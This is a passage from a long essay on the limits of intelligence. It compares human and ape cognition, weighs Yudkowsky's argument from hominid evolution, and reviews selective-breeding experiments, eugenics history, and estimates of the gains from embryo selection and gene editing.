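*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known attempt to find out. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. Some tasks were physical, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture, or working out what someone was trying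 to do.

If humans simply had better all-purpose brains, the children should have won by a similar margin on both kinds of task. They did not.

| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

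Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills give a child access to everything its group has already worked out. Language, arithmetic and science come later, through culture. Like Chollet, they think a child without a culture would develop few such abilities. They also mention that a general grasp of unseen causes, including other people's thoughts, may be what distinguishes humans, because the children beat the apes on the physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as food making a cup rattle.

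The tie between the children and the chimpanzees on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. A toddler who equals a ten-year-old ape may well grow into an adult far ahead of any ape. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute that later growth to culture, but the test can't separate the effect of culture from that of a larger brain growing.

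It is also unclear whether the tasks are sensitive enough. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that the results of 18 macaques and baboons were largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar outcome for birds. If baboons can score about as well as apes that have several times as many neurons, similar scores for children and chimpanzees do not show that our extra neurons are unimportant.

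The social gap may also be narrower than the scores suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reviews experiments in which chimpanzees watched a person who wrongly believed that an object was in a certain place. The chimpanzees knew the object was gone, but they looked towards that place as though they expected the person to search there.

Culture and individual intelligence may have evolved together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, which gives them more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two species in zoos, where their surroundings were alike, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that animals with more to learn from others evolve brains that are better at learning in general, though two species can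 differ for many other reasons.

Humans differ from apes partly because human brains can take in human culture. If culture alone explained the difference, intensive training would have brought chimpanzees closer to human language. But no individual brain could have produced modern science from scratch, and much of the difference comes from thousands of years of accumulated human work.

### Yudkowsky's argument from hominid evolution

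Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that intelligence does not get steeply harder to improve as it rises. After the human line split from that of chimpanzees, its brains grew by a factor of three or four (he says four) and kept the same general layout. If each gain in ability had required exponentially more hardware, they would have had to grow a hundredfold. The later stages also did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. The change from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus* took roughly as long as the change from *Homo erectus* to us.

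He finds further evidence in the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had little value, selection would favor using less energy over thinking more, and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains became more efficient and grew anyway, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

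The mathematics of selection supports him up to a point. If a mutation gives its bearers a fraction *s* more offspring than average, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2*s*, and in a population of *N* it takes about

2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations

to do so. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the time 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises tenfold. If improvements to the brain had become nearly worthless, evolution would have almost stopped making them. But *s* measures offspring, which are not the same as intelligence. If everybody wanted to mate with the cleverest person in the group, a tiny gain in cleverness could bring a large gain in offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that his argument weakens to whatever extent this happened.

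He also argues that if each step had been much harder than the last, chimpanzees should have had time to take some of the earlier steps we took, perhaps as far as a simple language. This argument is less convincing, because we once had close rivals in the Neanderthals, who had brains at least as large as ours but died out.

The most serious objection to his argument is that our lead over apes may come mostly from culture rather than from individual brains. People reached the Moon because there are billions of us, and because we speak, write and build on what others have done. A species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. If that step produced most of our lead, we should not expect a better brain than ours to bring another gain of the same size.

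Yudkowsky answers that we may have only just crossed this threshold. Humans pass on knowledge slowly through speech and text, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills between themselves. A critic can reply that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky responds that the printing press, which came long after speech and writing, seems to have brought larger gains than either. He gives much less weight to the idea that human minds have crossed a threshold of universality and can already think any thought. He admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

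The culture reply seriously weakens the argument as a case for minds of higher quality, because it attributes part of our lead over apes to numbers and communication. It does less to weaken the broader claim that something could far surpass us. If pooling knowledge took a primate from using sticks to building spacecraft, a population of machines that pooled knowledge better might also advance a great deal.

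### Luck that observers cannot see

The argument from hominid evolution also faces the objection that commentators raised against Chalmers, that only species lucky enough to evolve intelligence can ask about it. This problem is known as observer selection. Yudkowsky summarises Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's analysis of it and explains it with a story about lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks, but every lock takes at least ten hours on average, and some take a hundred. Nearly all the lockpickers fail. The few who succeed must have been lucky with every lock, and on average they take no longer to open a hundred-hour lock than a ten-hour one.

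The time a step took does not reveal how unlikely it was, but a very short time suggests that it was not extremely unlikely. In the few cases where evolution completes every step by luck, the very unlikely steps are spread out over the whole period. Suppose evolution had five billion years and needed five such steps. The chance that a particular one took less than 6 million years is only about 0.6%, and the chance that it took less than 50 million is about 5%. So the rise from apes to humans was probably not an extraordinary stroke of luck, and neither was the rise from mouse-like animals, but the origin of life or of complex cells may well have been.

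Observer selection thus weakens the claim that evolution shows that the whole path to intelligence was easy, but it has little effect on Yudkowsky's argument about the last few million years. AI engineers have even less reason to worry about early luck, since they do not have to repeat the origin of life.

### Whether another such step lies above us

A gap in intelligence as large as the one between worms and humans is possible, because that gap already exists. Natural selection produced it without foresight, by keeping mutations whose carriers happened to leave more offspring. Engineers can do things that natural selection almost never does. For example, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely turning wheel, because a half-formed wheel is useless to an animal, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work back from it.

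Human brains stopped growing because of bodily constraints that a data centre doesn't have, not because intelligence had reached its limit. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain also has to be fed. Herculano-Houzel estimates that every billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories a day, or 516 for a whole human brain, and thinks our ancestors may have been able to feed so many only because they learned to cook.

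All this makes a further step beyond human intelligence more plausible, but we can't infer that there is one, or how large it would be. Yudkowsky says he knows of no reason why intelligence should become sharply harder to improve just above the human level. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes it does, but we have no animal more intelligent than us on which to test it. Bostrom has suggested that we may be the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, because culture changes so much faster than genes that the first species able to build cities would build them before evolving much further. If he is right, we are near the bottom of the range of minds that can do science, though he does not say how far up the range goes.

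A brain that had 285 million times as many neurons as ours, the same ratio as between ours and the worm's, would have about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> neurons. If it used as much power per neuron as a human brain, it would need about seven gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. People could supply that much power. But adding neurons is not enough to produce greater intelligence, since elephants have three times as many as we do. The builders would also have to find out how to connect the neurons, with no animal to copy.

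## What breeding experiments show about selecting for intelligence

Breeders can change an animal's brain without knowing how it works, by choosing which animals reproduce. Farmers bred this way long before anyone knew about genes, and one experiment on maize has continued for more than a hundred generations. The results show how far selection can take a trait beyond its original range, though the trait was usually much simpler than intelligence.

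### The breeder's equation

Geneticists predict the effect of one generation of selection with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*<sup>2</sup> × *S*

Here *S*, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, and *R*, the response, is how far their children exceed that same average. The narrow-sense heritability, *h*<sup>2</sup>, is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to additive genetic effects, meaning effects that add up. Children inherit only this part of their parents' advantage. The rest came from upbringing, luck, or combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up.

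Suppose, for illustration, that IQ has a narrow-sense heritability of 0.4 and that only the top-scoring tenth of people become parents. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, a figure known as the selection intensity. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the parents average about 26.3 points above the mean. On average, their children inherit 0.4 of that advantage, so the mean rises by about 10.5 points in one generation.

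If nothing else changed, ten generations would add 105 points in about 250 years. The average person would then score 205 on today's scale, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach now. (A score that high is only shorthand for a shift of seven standard deviations.)

But Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, points out that the equation strictly predicts only the first generation, because selection changes the genetic differences it acts on. Parents who all come from the top tenth are more alike than parents chosen at random, so their families differ less from one another. Geneticists call this the Bulmer effect. It soon levels off, because the shuffling of genes creates new differences within each family. In the example, the gain per generation falls from 10.5 points to 9.1 in the second generation and settles at about 8.6, so the total after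 ten generations is about 89 points instead of 105.

Variation also disappears by chance when few individuals breed. The geneticist Alan Robertson calculated how much this limits selection on a trait that depends on very many genes of tiny effect. *The “New Synthesis”* (2022) explains that the total change selection can produce in such a trait is about 2*N*<sub>e</sub> times the change in the first generation. *N*<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals after allowing for relatedness and unequal family sizes. Even with an *N*<sub>e</sub> of only 50, the limit would be a hundred times the first generation's gain, and getting halfway there would take about 70 generations, or about 1,700 years in humans.

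Heritability can also change. Hill describes it as a property of a population in a particular environment. If the children in the example grew up with very unequal food and schooling, genes would account for less of the difference in their scores, and choosing the highest scorers would achieve less.

### Maize and chickens

In 1896 researchers in Illinois began breeding maize for the amount of protein and oil in its kernels. They selected some lines for high values and others for low. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations.

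| Trait | Original maize | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

Most of this change came late. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reports that after up to seventeen years of work, the high-protein line had risen only from 10.9% to 14.83%. The high lines kept responding to selection even though no outside plants were added. The low lines stopped because oil content cannot fall below zero and a kernel probably needs some protein to sprout. The low lines still had variation to select from, since they responded quickly when the researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, as *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* describes.

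Selection could continue for so long because many genes affected oil content. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high and low oil lines that revealed at least 50 regions of DNA behind the difference, none of which accounted for more than 2% of it. When each gene has such a small effect, selection takes a long time to use up the helpful variants. Hill adds that new mutations supplied part of the later response, although most of it came from variation in the original plants.

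Broilers, chickens raised for meat, have changed even faster. To separate the effects of breeding and better feed, researchers raised a strain preserved from 1957 alongside a commercial strain from 2001. At eight weeks, on the same modern feed, the old birds weighed 0.81 kilograms and the new ones 3.95. By comparing old and new feeds, they found that at least 80% of the increase in weight was genetic.

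Hill reports that intensive selection for fast growth weakened broilers' legs and lowered their survival. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that the birds' muscles outgrew their hearts and lungs, which can leave them short of oxygen and prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the belly. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) cautions that fast growth does not inevitably cause heart failure. Breeders have also reversed some of the damage by selecting for leg health and survival as well as growth.

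### Rats, mice and guppies

Few experiments have selected for anything close to intelligence. The psychologist Edward Tolman tried to breed rats that were good at mazes in the early 1920s, but he gave up after two generations because each rat's scores varied so much from one run to the next. Robert Tryon then used an automatic maze with 17 units, which measured the rats more reliably. He mated the rats that made the fewest errors ("bright") with each other, and did the same with those that made the most ("dull"). To check the influence of upbringing, he had dull mothers raise bright pups and vice versa. After seven generations the scores of the two strains hardly overlapped, according to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a survey by the writer Gwern Branwen.

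Some psychologists have suspected that Tryon's expectations influenced his results. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary rats, told them that some of the rats were bright and others dull, and found that the supposedly bright ones did slightly better. Branwen replies that this difference was far smaller than Tryon's and only just statistically significant, and that nobody handled Tryon's rats during the tests. His case that Tryon changed the rats' genes is convincing.

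It is less clear what those genes did. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) notes that a rat could have solved Tryon's maze by memorising a sequence of turns, or by following the scent of earlier rats. Selection improves whatever the test measures, so Tryon may have bred for a better sense of smell. When Tolman later offered both strains a shortcut to food, about equal numbers of bright and dull rats took it. Gizmodo mentions a study that attributed the difference between the strains to motivation. Branwen also accepts that the gain was mostly specific to mazes, with no rise in general intelligence.

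Perepelkina and Poletaeva (2022), in *Selection of Mice for Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution*, bred mice for a test that seems to need more reasoning. They put each mouse in a brightly lit box with an underpass to a dark compartment, where mice feel safer, then blocked the underpass with a plug that the mouse could pull or push aside. After five generations, more mice in the successful line could solve the problem. But most of the unsuccessful mice also pawed at the plug, so they probably knew the underpass was there. The successful mice were also quicker when nothing blocked the way and ate more cheese in an unfamiliar place, which suggests they were less anxious. An earlier attempt to breed mice for another reasoning task worked at first, but the advantage faded in later generations.

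Other researchers have bred guppies directly for brain size. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches before killing the parents. They then bred from the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines after two generations. By the fifth generation, the difference was 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%.

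In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report training second-generation females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols. They then removed the food and recorded which card each fish approached first. The large-brained females chose correctly more often. They also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, which is expected if a bigger brain takes energy from the rest of the body.

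Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, objected that large-brained fish might be hungrier and so get more practice at finding food, or might have an inborn preference for four symbols. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the two lines were equally willing to eat in a separate experiment, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports no such link in seventh-generation females on a task in which the rewarded choice kept changing. A bigger brain seems to help guppies with some kinds of learning but not others.

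None of these animals could do anything entirely beyond its unselected relatives, which a worm-sized gap would require. Some ordinary mice can also move the plug, and ordinary guppies can learn to tell two symbols from four. However, these animals were selected for the trait in question for at most seven generations, compared with more than a hundred for the maize, so the experiments can't show what a long programme would produce.

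### Hsu's extrapolation

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, has tried to calculate how far such a programme could raise intelligence. In Hsu (2014), *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, he assumes that about 10,000 genetic variants influence intelligence, each adding a small effect. If *N* such variants vary independently, the number of favourable ones differs between people mostly by chance, like the number of heads in long runs of coin tosses. One standard deviation in the trait then corresponds to about √*N* variants, or 100 when *N* is 10,000. A person with the favourable version of every variant would be about √*N*, or again 100, standard deviations above average.

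Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann, widely considered one of the cleverest people of the twentieth century, at about six standard deviations above average. He believes that existing human genetic variants could be combined to produce someone as far above von Neumann as von Neumann was above an ordinary person. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, published in Nautilus, he converted the hundred standard deviations into an IQ of more than 1,000, though he doubted that the scale means anything at that level. No such person has ever lived because, if each favourable version is as common as its alternative, the chance of inheriting all 10,000 is one in 2<sup>10,000</sup>.

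The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Hsu obtained it by comparing the DNA of several thousand people and measuring how much the number of differences between two people increased with the gap between their scores. He found about 40 extra differences for each standard deviation, but the random noise in his method was equivalent to 50 to 100. He therefore treats 10,000 as a rough upper limit, reasoning that a much larger number would have clearly exceeded the noise.

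The figure of 100 standard deviations has another problem, which is that it ignores how common the variants are. Hsu leaves this out for simplicity, but his data suggested that the unfavourable versions are rare, with frequencies of about 10% to 20%. Most people would then already have the favourable version in most places and have less to gain. If the unfavourable version has frequency *p*, the number that people carry averages *Np* with a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), so the room for improvement is

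*Np* / √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) = √(*Np*/(1 − *p*)) standard deviations.

With 10,000 variants, this gives 100 standard deviations if *p* is 50%, 50 if it is 20% and 33 if it is 10%. At 10%, the average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants, and losing them all would add about 500 IQ points, compared with 1,500 at 50%. That would still put the person far above von Neumann. At 8.6 points a generation, as in the earlier example, selective breeding would take about 58 generations, or 1,450 years, to get there, even if the gains never slowed.

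Hsu cites the maize as evidence that such distances are possible, quoting the geneticist James Crow's figure of 32 standard deviations of the original population between the high and low oil lines. But breeders pushed these lines in opposite directions, and judging by the percentages, the high line accounts for about four-fifths of the distance, or 25 standard deviations. This is still a very large change, and it is the best evidence that a trait can move far outside its natural range. The maize breeders did something rather like turning up every gene with a knob, without knowing which genes they were changing. The blog post *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) derides Hsu for imagining that someone could turn up genes in this way.

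### Whether the effects would keep adding up

Kernel oil is a simpler trait than intelligence, and genes whose effects add up within the normal range may stop doing so far outside it. Hsu argues that interactions between genes should matter little. If two unfavourable variants each have a frequency of 10%, only about 1% of people inherit both, so any extra effect of having both contributes little to the differences between people.

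This is a good argument about ordinary people, who differ from one another by a few dozen variants out of the thousand or so that each carries. It doesn't show what would happen if all thousand were corrected at once. Suppose that each correction makes the next one 0.3% less useful. Two people one standard deviation apart differ by 30 corrections, over which the value of a correction falls by only about 9%, and researchers could easily miss that. But 1,000 corrections would yield a total gain of fewer than 11 standard deviations instead of 33. IQ tests might also hide the effect, because psychologists adjust the scores to fit a bell curve.

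Hill also warns against concluding that genes act additively just because most genetic differences between people are additive. Interactions between rare variants look additive for purely statistical reasons. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) describes the question of additivity in human traits as not fully settled. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of monkeyflowers, found that a variant's average effect depended strongly on the plant's other genes, and predicts that such effects would shift as selection continued.

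Interactions between genes need not stop a breeding programme. In the maize, the genes behind the difference in oil acted almost additively even after 70 generations. *Family-based selection* (2025) describes a simulation in which interactions slowed the response to selection, but the population still reached a similar level after 100 generations. Breeders can test real plants and animals every generation and keep whatever works, whereas someone who edited 10,000 variants at once would have to rely on estimates made in people with different combinations of genes. Hsu's perfect genome would require changing many variants at once in this way, so the success of step-by-step breeding only partly supports it.

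Side effects are a more practical worry. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (2017) notes that a genetic variant that affects one human trait often affects many others. Hill argues that this must be widespread when so many genes influence a single trait. In the guppies, selection for bigger brains also changed males' sexual traits, and *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) linked bigger brains to a more proactive personality. Selection for human intelligence might similarly produce illness, infertility or an unwanted temperament.

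Breeders can guard against side effects by also selecting for health, but this slows progress. If they give equal weight to ten unrelated traits that are equally heritable, each improves only about 1/√10 as fast as it would if selected alone. In the IQ example, the first generation's gain would drop from 10.5 points to 3.3.

The objection that selection would run out of genetic variation is weaker. Commercial chickens have lost about half the gene variants found in their wild ancestor, the red jungle fowl, yet Hill reports that the heritability of their body weight is still about 25%. Humans have a far larger breeding population than any flock. Selection is more likely to reach a physical limit, as it did in the low-oil maize, and nobody knows where that limit lies for the human brain.

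### The case against breeding people

Even if selection worked perfectly, somebody would have to decide who could have children. In the example, nine in ten people have none, so each couple in the remaining tenth would need to raise about twenty children to adulthood to keep the population from shrinking. Selecting only the fathers and letting every woman have children would halve the gain to about 5.3 points a generation, and most men would still be forbidden to become fathers. A large population would not accept such rules without force, because people want children too much and for too many reasons.

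Even a breeding programme limited to a small group of volunteers would depend on people who have not been born. If the volunteers' children married ordinary people, the gain of 10.5 points would fall to about 5.3 in the grandchildren and 2.6 in the generation after that. To keep the gain, the group would have to control whom its members' descendants married for centuries, and those descendants would never have volunteered. Hsu thinks ethical questions about human genetic engineering deserve serious attention, but he is writing about embryo selection and gene editing, which need not stop anyone from having children.

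Governments have already tried to control human reproduction. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the idea of improving humanity by selective breeding, and Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. During the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". Germany sterilised around 400,000 people under a 1933 law, and from 1939 German doctors and officials murdered more than 200,000 disabled people.

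These programmes show what can happen when a state has the power over reproduction that selective breeding requires, including the power to decide whose intelligence counts as too low. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck on the grounds that she, her mother and her baby daughter Vivian, who later made her school's honour roll, were all mentally deficient. The programmes did not test whether selection can raise intelligence, and their cruelty doesn't make the breeder's equation false.

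## What human genetic data say about embryo selection and gene editing

Embryo selection applies the principle of breeding to the possible children of one couple. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory and let the embryos grow for a few days. They can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA, and transfer the embryo with the highest polygenic score to the womb. The gain depends mostly on how well that score predicts intelligence.

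### From DNA samples to a polygenic score

Researchers build polygenic scores from genome-wide association studies. They collect DNA and test results, often from hundreds of thousands of people, and look at around a million places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each place a person has zero, one or two copies of a given letter. They estimate how much the average test result changes with each extra copy, after allowing for age, sex and ancestry. Because a million comparisons produce many false positives, they usually accept a link only if chance would produce one at least that strong less than once in 20 million tries.

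To score a new person, they multiply the number of copies at each place by its estimated effect and add up the results:

score = *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>*m*</sub>*x*<sub>*m*</sub>

Here *x* is the number of copies and *β* is the effect of each. The researchers then check the score on people who were not in the original study. If the score's correlation with their test results is *r*, it explains a share *r*<sup>2</sup> of the variance, a measure of how much people differ.

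Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the best scores for intelligence at about 5% of the variance, from studies of some 300,000 people. For years of schooling, which overlaps heavily with intelligence, the figure rose from 3.2% to 11% when studies grew from about 300,000 people to 1.1 million. They give a formula for this growth:

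*r*<sup>2</sup> = *h*<sup>2</sup> / (1 + *M*/(*Nh*<sup>2</sup>))

*N* is the number of people in the study, *M* is the effective number of separate places in the genome, and *h*<sup>2</sup> here is the share of variance that all the measured variants could explain if their effects were known exactly. A larger study brings *r*<sup>2</sup> closer to *h*<sup>2</sup> but cannot raise it above *h*<sup>2</sup>. Most studies so far have measured only common variants, and Karavani and colleagues cite family research in which rare variants accounted for more than half of the genetic variation in cognitive ability.

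A genetic score can predict test results partly for reasons unrelated to the child's own brain. Parents with many variants linked to schooling tend to have more education and money, so they give their children a different home as well as different genes. Some variants are also more common in richer regions or ethnic groups. Comparing siblings removes most of these effects, since siblings share their parents, ancestry and usually their home, and chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child gets. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that this comparison matters most to companies that screen embryos, because they only compare members of the same family.

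Scores also lose accuracy when researchers apply them to people of a different ancestry from those in the study. The DNA letter that researchers measure often doesn't affect the trait itself but lies near a variant that does, and people tend to inherit the two together. Populations differ in which variants occur together and in how common each variant is. Most of the large studies have used people of European descent, so the scores work best for them.

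*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), whose authors work for a company that sells the score they tested, reports that the score explains 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test. This is the highest accuracy reported so far; earlier scores had not exceeded 10%. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations in the test result, compared with 0.406 in the wider population, so the score kept about 88% of its strength within families. It kept about 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the second group had only 136 people.

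The reasoning test has only 13 questions, and people often get a different score when they retake it. The researchers corrected for this noise, which raised the sibling figure from 0.355 to 0.456. The correction is standard, and it makes sense for embryos because parents care more about a child's ability than about the child's score on one short test. But the corrected figure depends on a separate estimate of how noisy the test is.

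The paper went through peer review, but outsiders cannot verify its main claim, the accuracy of the score, because the company kept the full method of building it secret for commercial reasons. All three reviewers initially asked for the method, and one recommended rejection. The editors acknowledged the problem but published the paper anyway. Until an independent group tests the score, 10% is a safer figure for calculations than 16%.

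### The gain from choosing one embryo

Brothers and sisters differ less than strangers do. If couples pair up at random, half the variance in a polygenic score lies between families and half within them, so the standard deviation among siblings is the population's divided by √2. The expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is therefore

gain = *E*(*n*) × *r* × 15/√2 IQ points,

where *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten embryos *E*(*n*) is about 1.54. A score that explains 10% of the variance has a correlation of √0.1, or 0.316, so the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6, which is about 5 points.

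That is the gain over a randomly chosen embryo if all ten could become babies. But about 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40, according to figures quoted by Karavani and colleagues. Others fail after transfer. The next table uses the company's 88% figure for siblings, with six usable embryos at 35 and four at 40. For illustration, half of those are assumed to fail to produce a baby.

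| Correction, each added to the last | Gain if the mother is 35 | Gain if the mother is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Weaker prediction between siblings | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes removed | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Half of the rest fail to produce a baby | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. With the same score and no corrections, choosing from a hundred embryos would give 8.4 points and choosing from a thousand about 11, because the best of a large group is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. A better score helps more, but the gain grows with the square root of the variance the score explains, so quadrupling that variance only doubles the gain.

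Karavani and colleagues tested this reasoning with simulated embryos. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men whose cognitive ability was known and simulated how reproduction would shuffle their DNA. Their genetic score explained 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five, which is closer to what a typical IVF cycle yields, gained about 2.5. They expected studies of ten million people to raise the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points.

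Karavani and colleagues also looked at 28 real families with about ten grown-up children each, using height because they had no intelligence test results. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. The score explained about a quarter of the variance in height, far more than any published score explains for intelligence. Even if parents' IQs and a child's DNA together revealed everything that genes contribute, they calculate that a selected child with an expected IQ of 106 could easily end up anywhere from 88 to 125.

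Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, had reached a much higher figure. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their paper, they expected the best of ten embryos to be 11.5 IQ points above the average one. They assumed that the predictable part of IQ varied among siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which in the formula above corresponds to a score explaining half the variance in intelligence. Their arithmetic is correct, but no existing score is nearly that accurate. Gwern Branwen calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that a perfect score built from common variants would explain about a third of the variance and give at most 9 points.

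People who disagree about enhancement now make similar estimates of the gain from embryo selection. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of enhancement, gives about 6 points for the best of ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the industry, also arrives at 6 points, under deliberately generous assumptions about future scores. *How to Make Superbabies* concedes that choosing from a bigger batch will never produce "superbabies". A gain of this size could matter to a family, and would raise a population's average if everyone used selection, but the child would still be well within the ordinary human range.

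### Selecting again before anyone is born

Selection could go much further if it did not have to wait for each generation to grow up. In 2009 Shulman described a way to avoid this wait, and he and Bostrom developed the idea in their 2014 paper, calling it iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would proceed as follows.

1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and keep the ones with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might take six months or less.
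3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough, then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Ten rounds of selection would take about five years, compared with 250 years for ten ordinary human generations. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. These upper limits assume a nearly ideal genetic score, and he expects the gain from each round to shrink. If the method achieved even half of that, the resulting children would probably include some of the most intelligent people who have ever lived.

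The main obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from eggs they had grown entirely in a dish, but human eggs take much longer to mature. Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that the method was not close to use in human reproduction. The method would also help with a single round of selection, by supplying many more embryos. Jonathan Anomaly, of the screening company Herasight, calls it a priority for that reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

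A laboratory-grown egg must have the right chemical marks on its DNA as well as the right DNA sequence. These marks control which genes are active, and the body resets them when it makes eggs and sperm. Some genes need the copy from one particular parent to be active and the other copy silent, and mistakes cause serious disorders such as Prader-Willi syndrome. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's survey of techniques, *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, calls having the right marks "epigenomic correctness" and treats it as a separate requirement from having the right sequence. He covers only methods that seem plausible to him within the next two decades.

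Repeated selection also needs many donors. If each cross joins two unrelated lines, five rounds require 32 founders, and each contributes only about 3% of the final child's DNA. Using fewer founders would bring together harmful recessive variants, which do damage when a child inherits the same one from both sides. Shulman and Bostrom suggest using some of the selection to remove such variants. They expect parents might find the method less appealing because the children would be less closely related to them.

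Another weakness of repeated embryo selection is that nobody would measure the intermediate generations, because no one grows up until the last round. Cattle breeders also choose young bulls by their DNA, which saves years of waiting, but they keep recording how the resulting cows perform and update their predictions. Each round of embryo selection shuffles the chromosomes again, so the measured DNA letters gradually become worse indicators of the variants they stand for, and the score loses accuracy while the laboratory continues to rely on it. If the score partly measured something other than intelligence, every round would also move the embryos further in that direction. The laboratory could limit these errors by stopping after a few rounds and waiting to see how the children turn out, but it would then lose most of the time it had saved.

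### Rewriting the variants

Gene editing would change the variants directly instead of relying on chance combinations. The usual tool is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers have adapted to cut DNA at a chosen sequence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. The announcement caused an international outcry, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

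Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated the possible effects of editing many sites in one embryo. For each disease, they took up to ten of the known variants that contribute most to risk, assumed that these variants cause the disease, and worked out how common it would be among people with the safer version at each site.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
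|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
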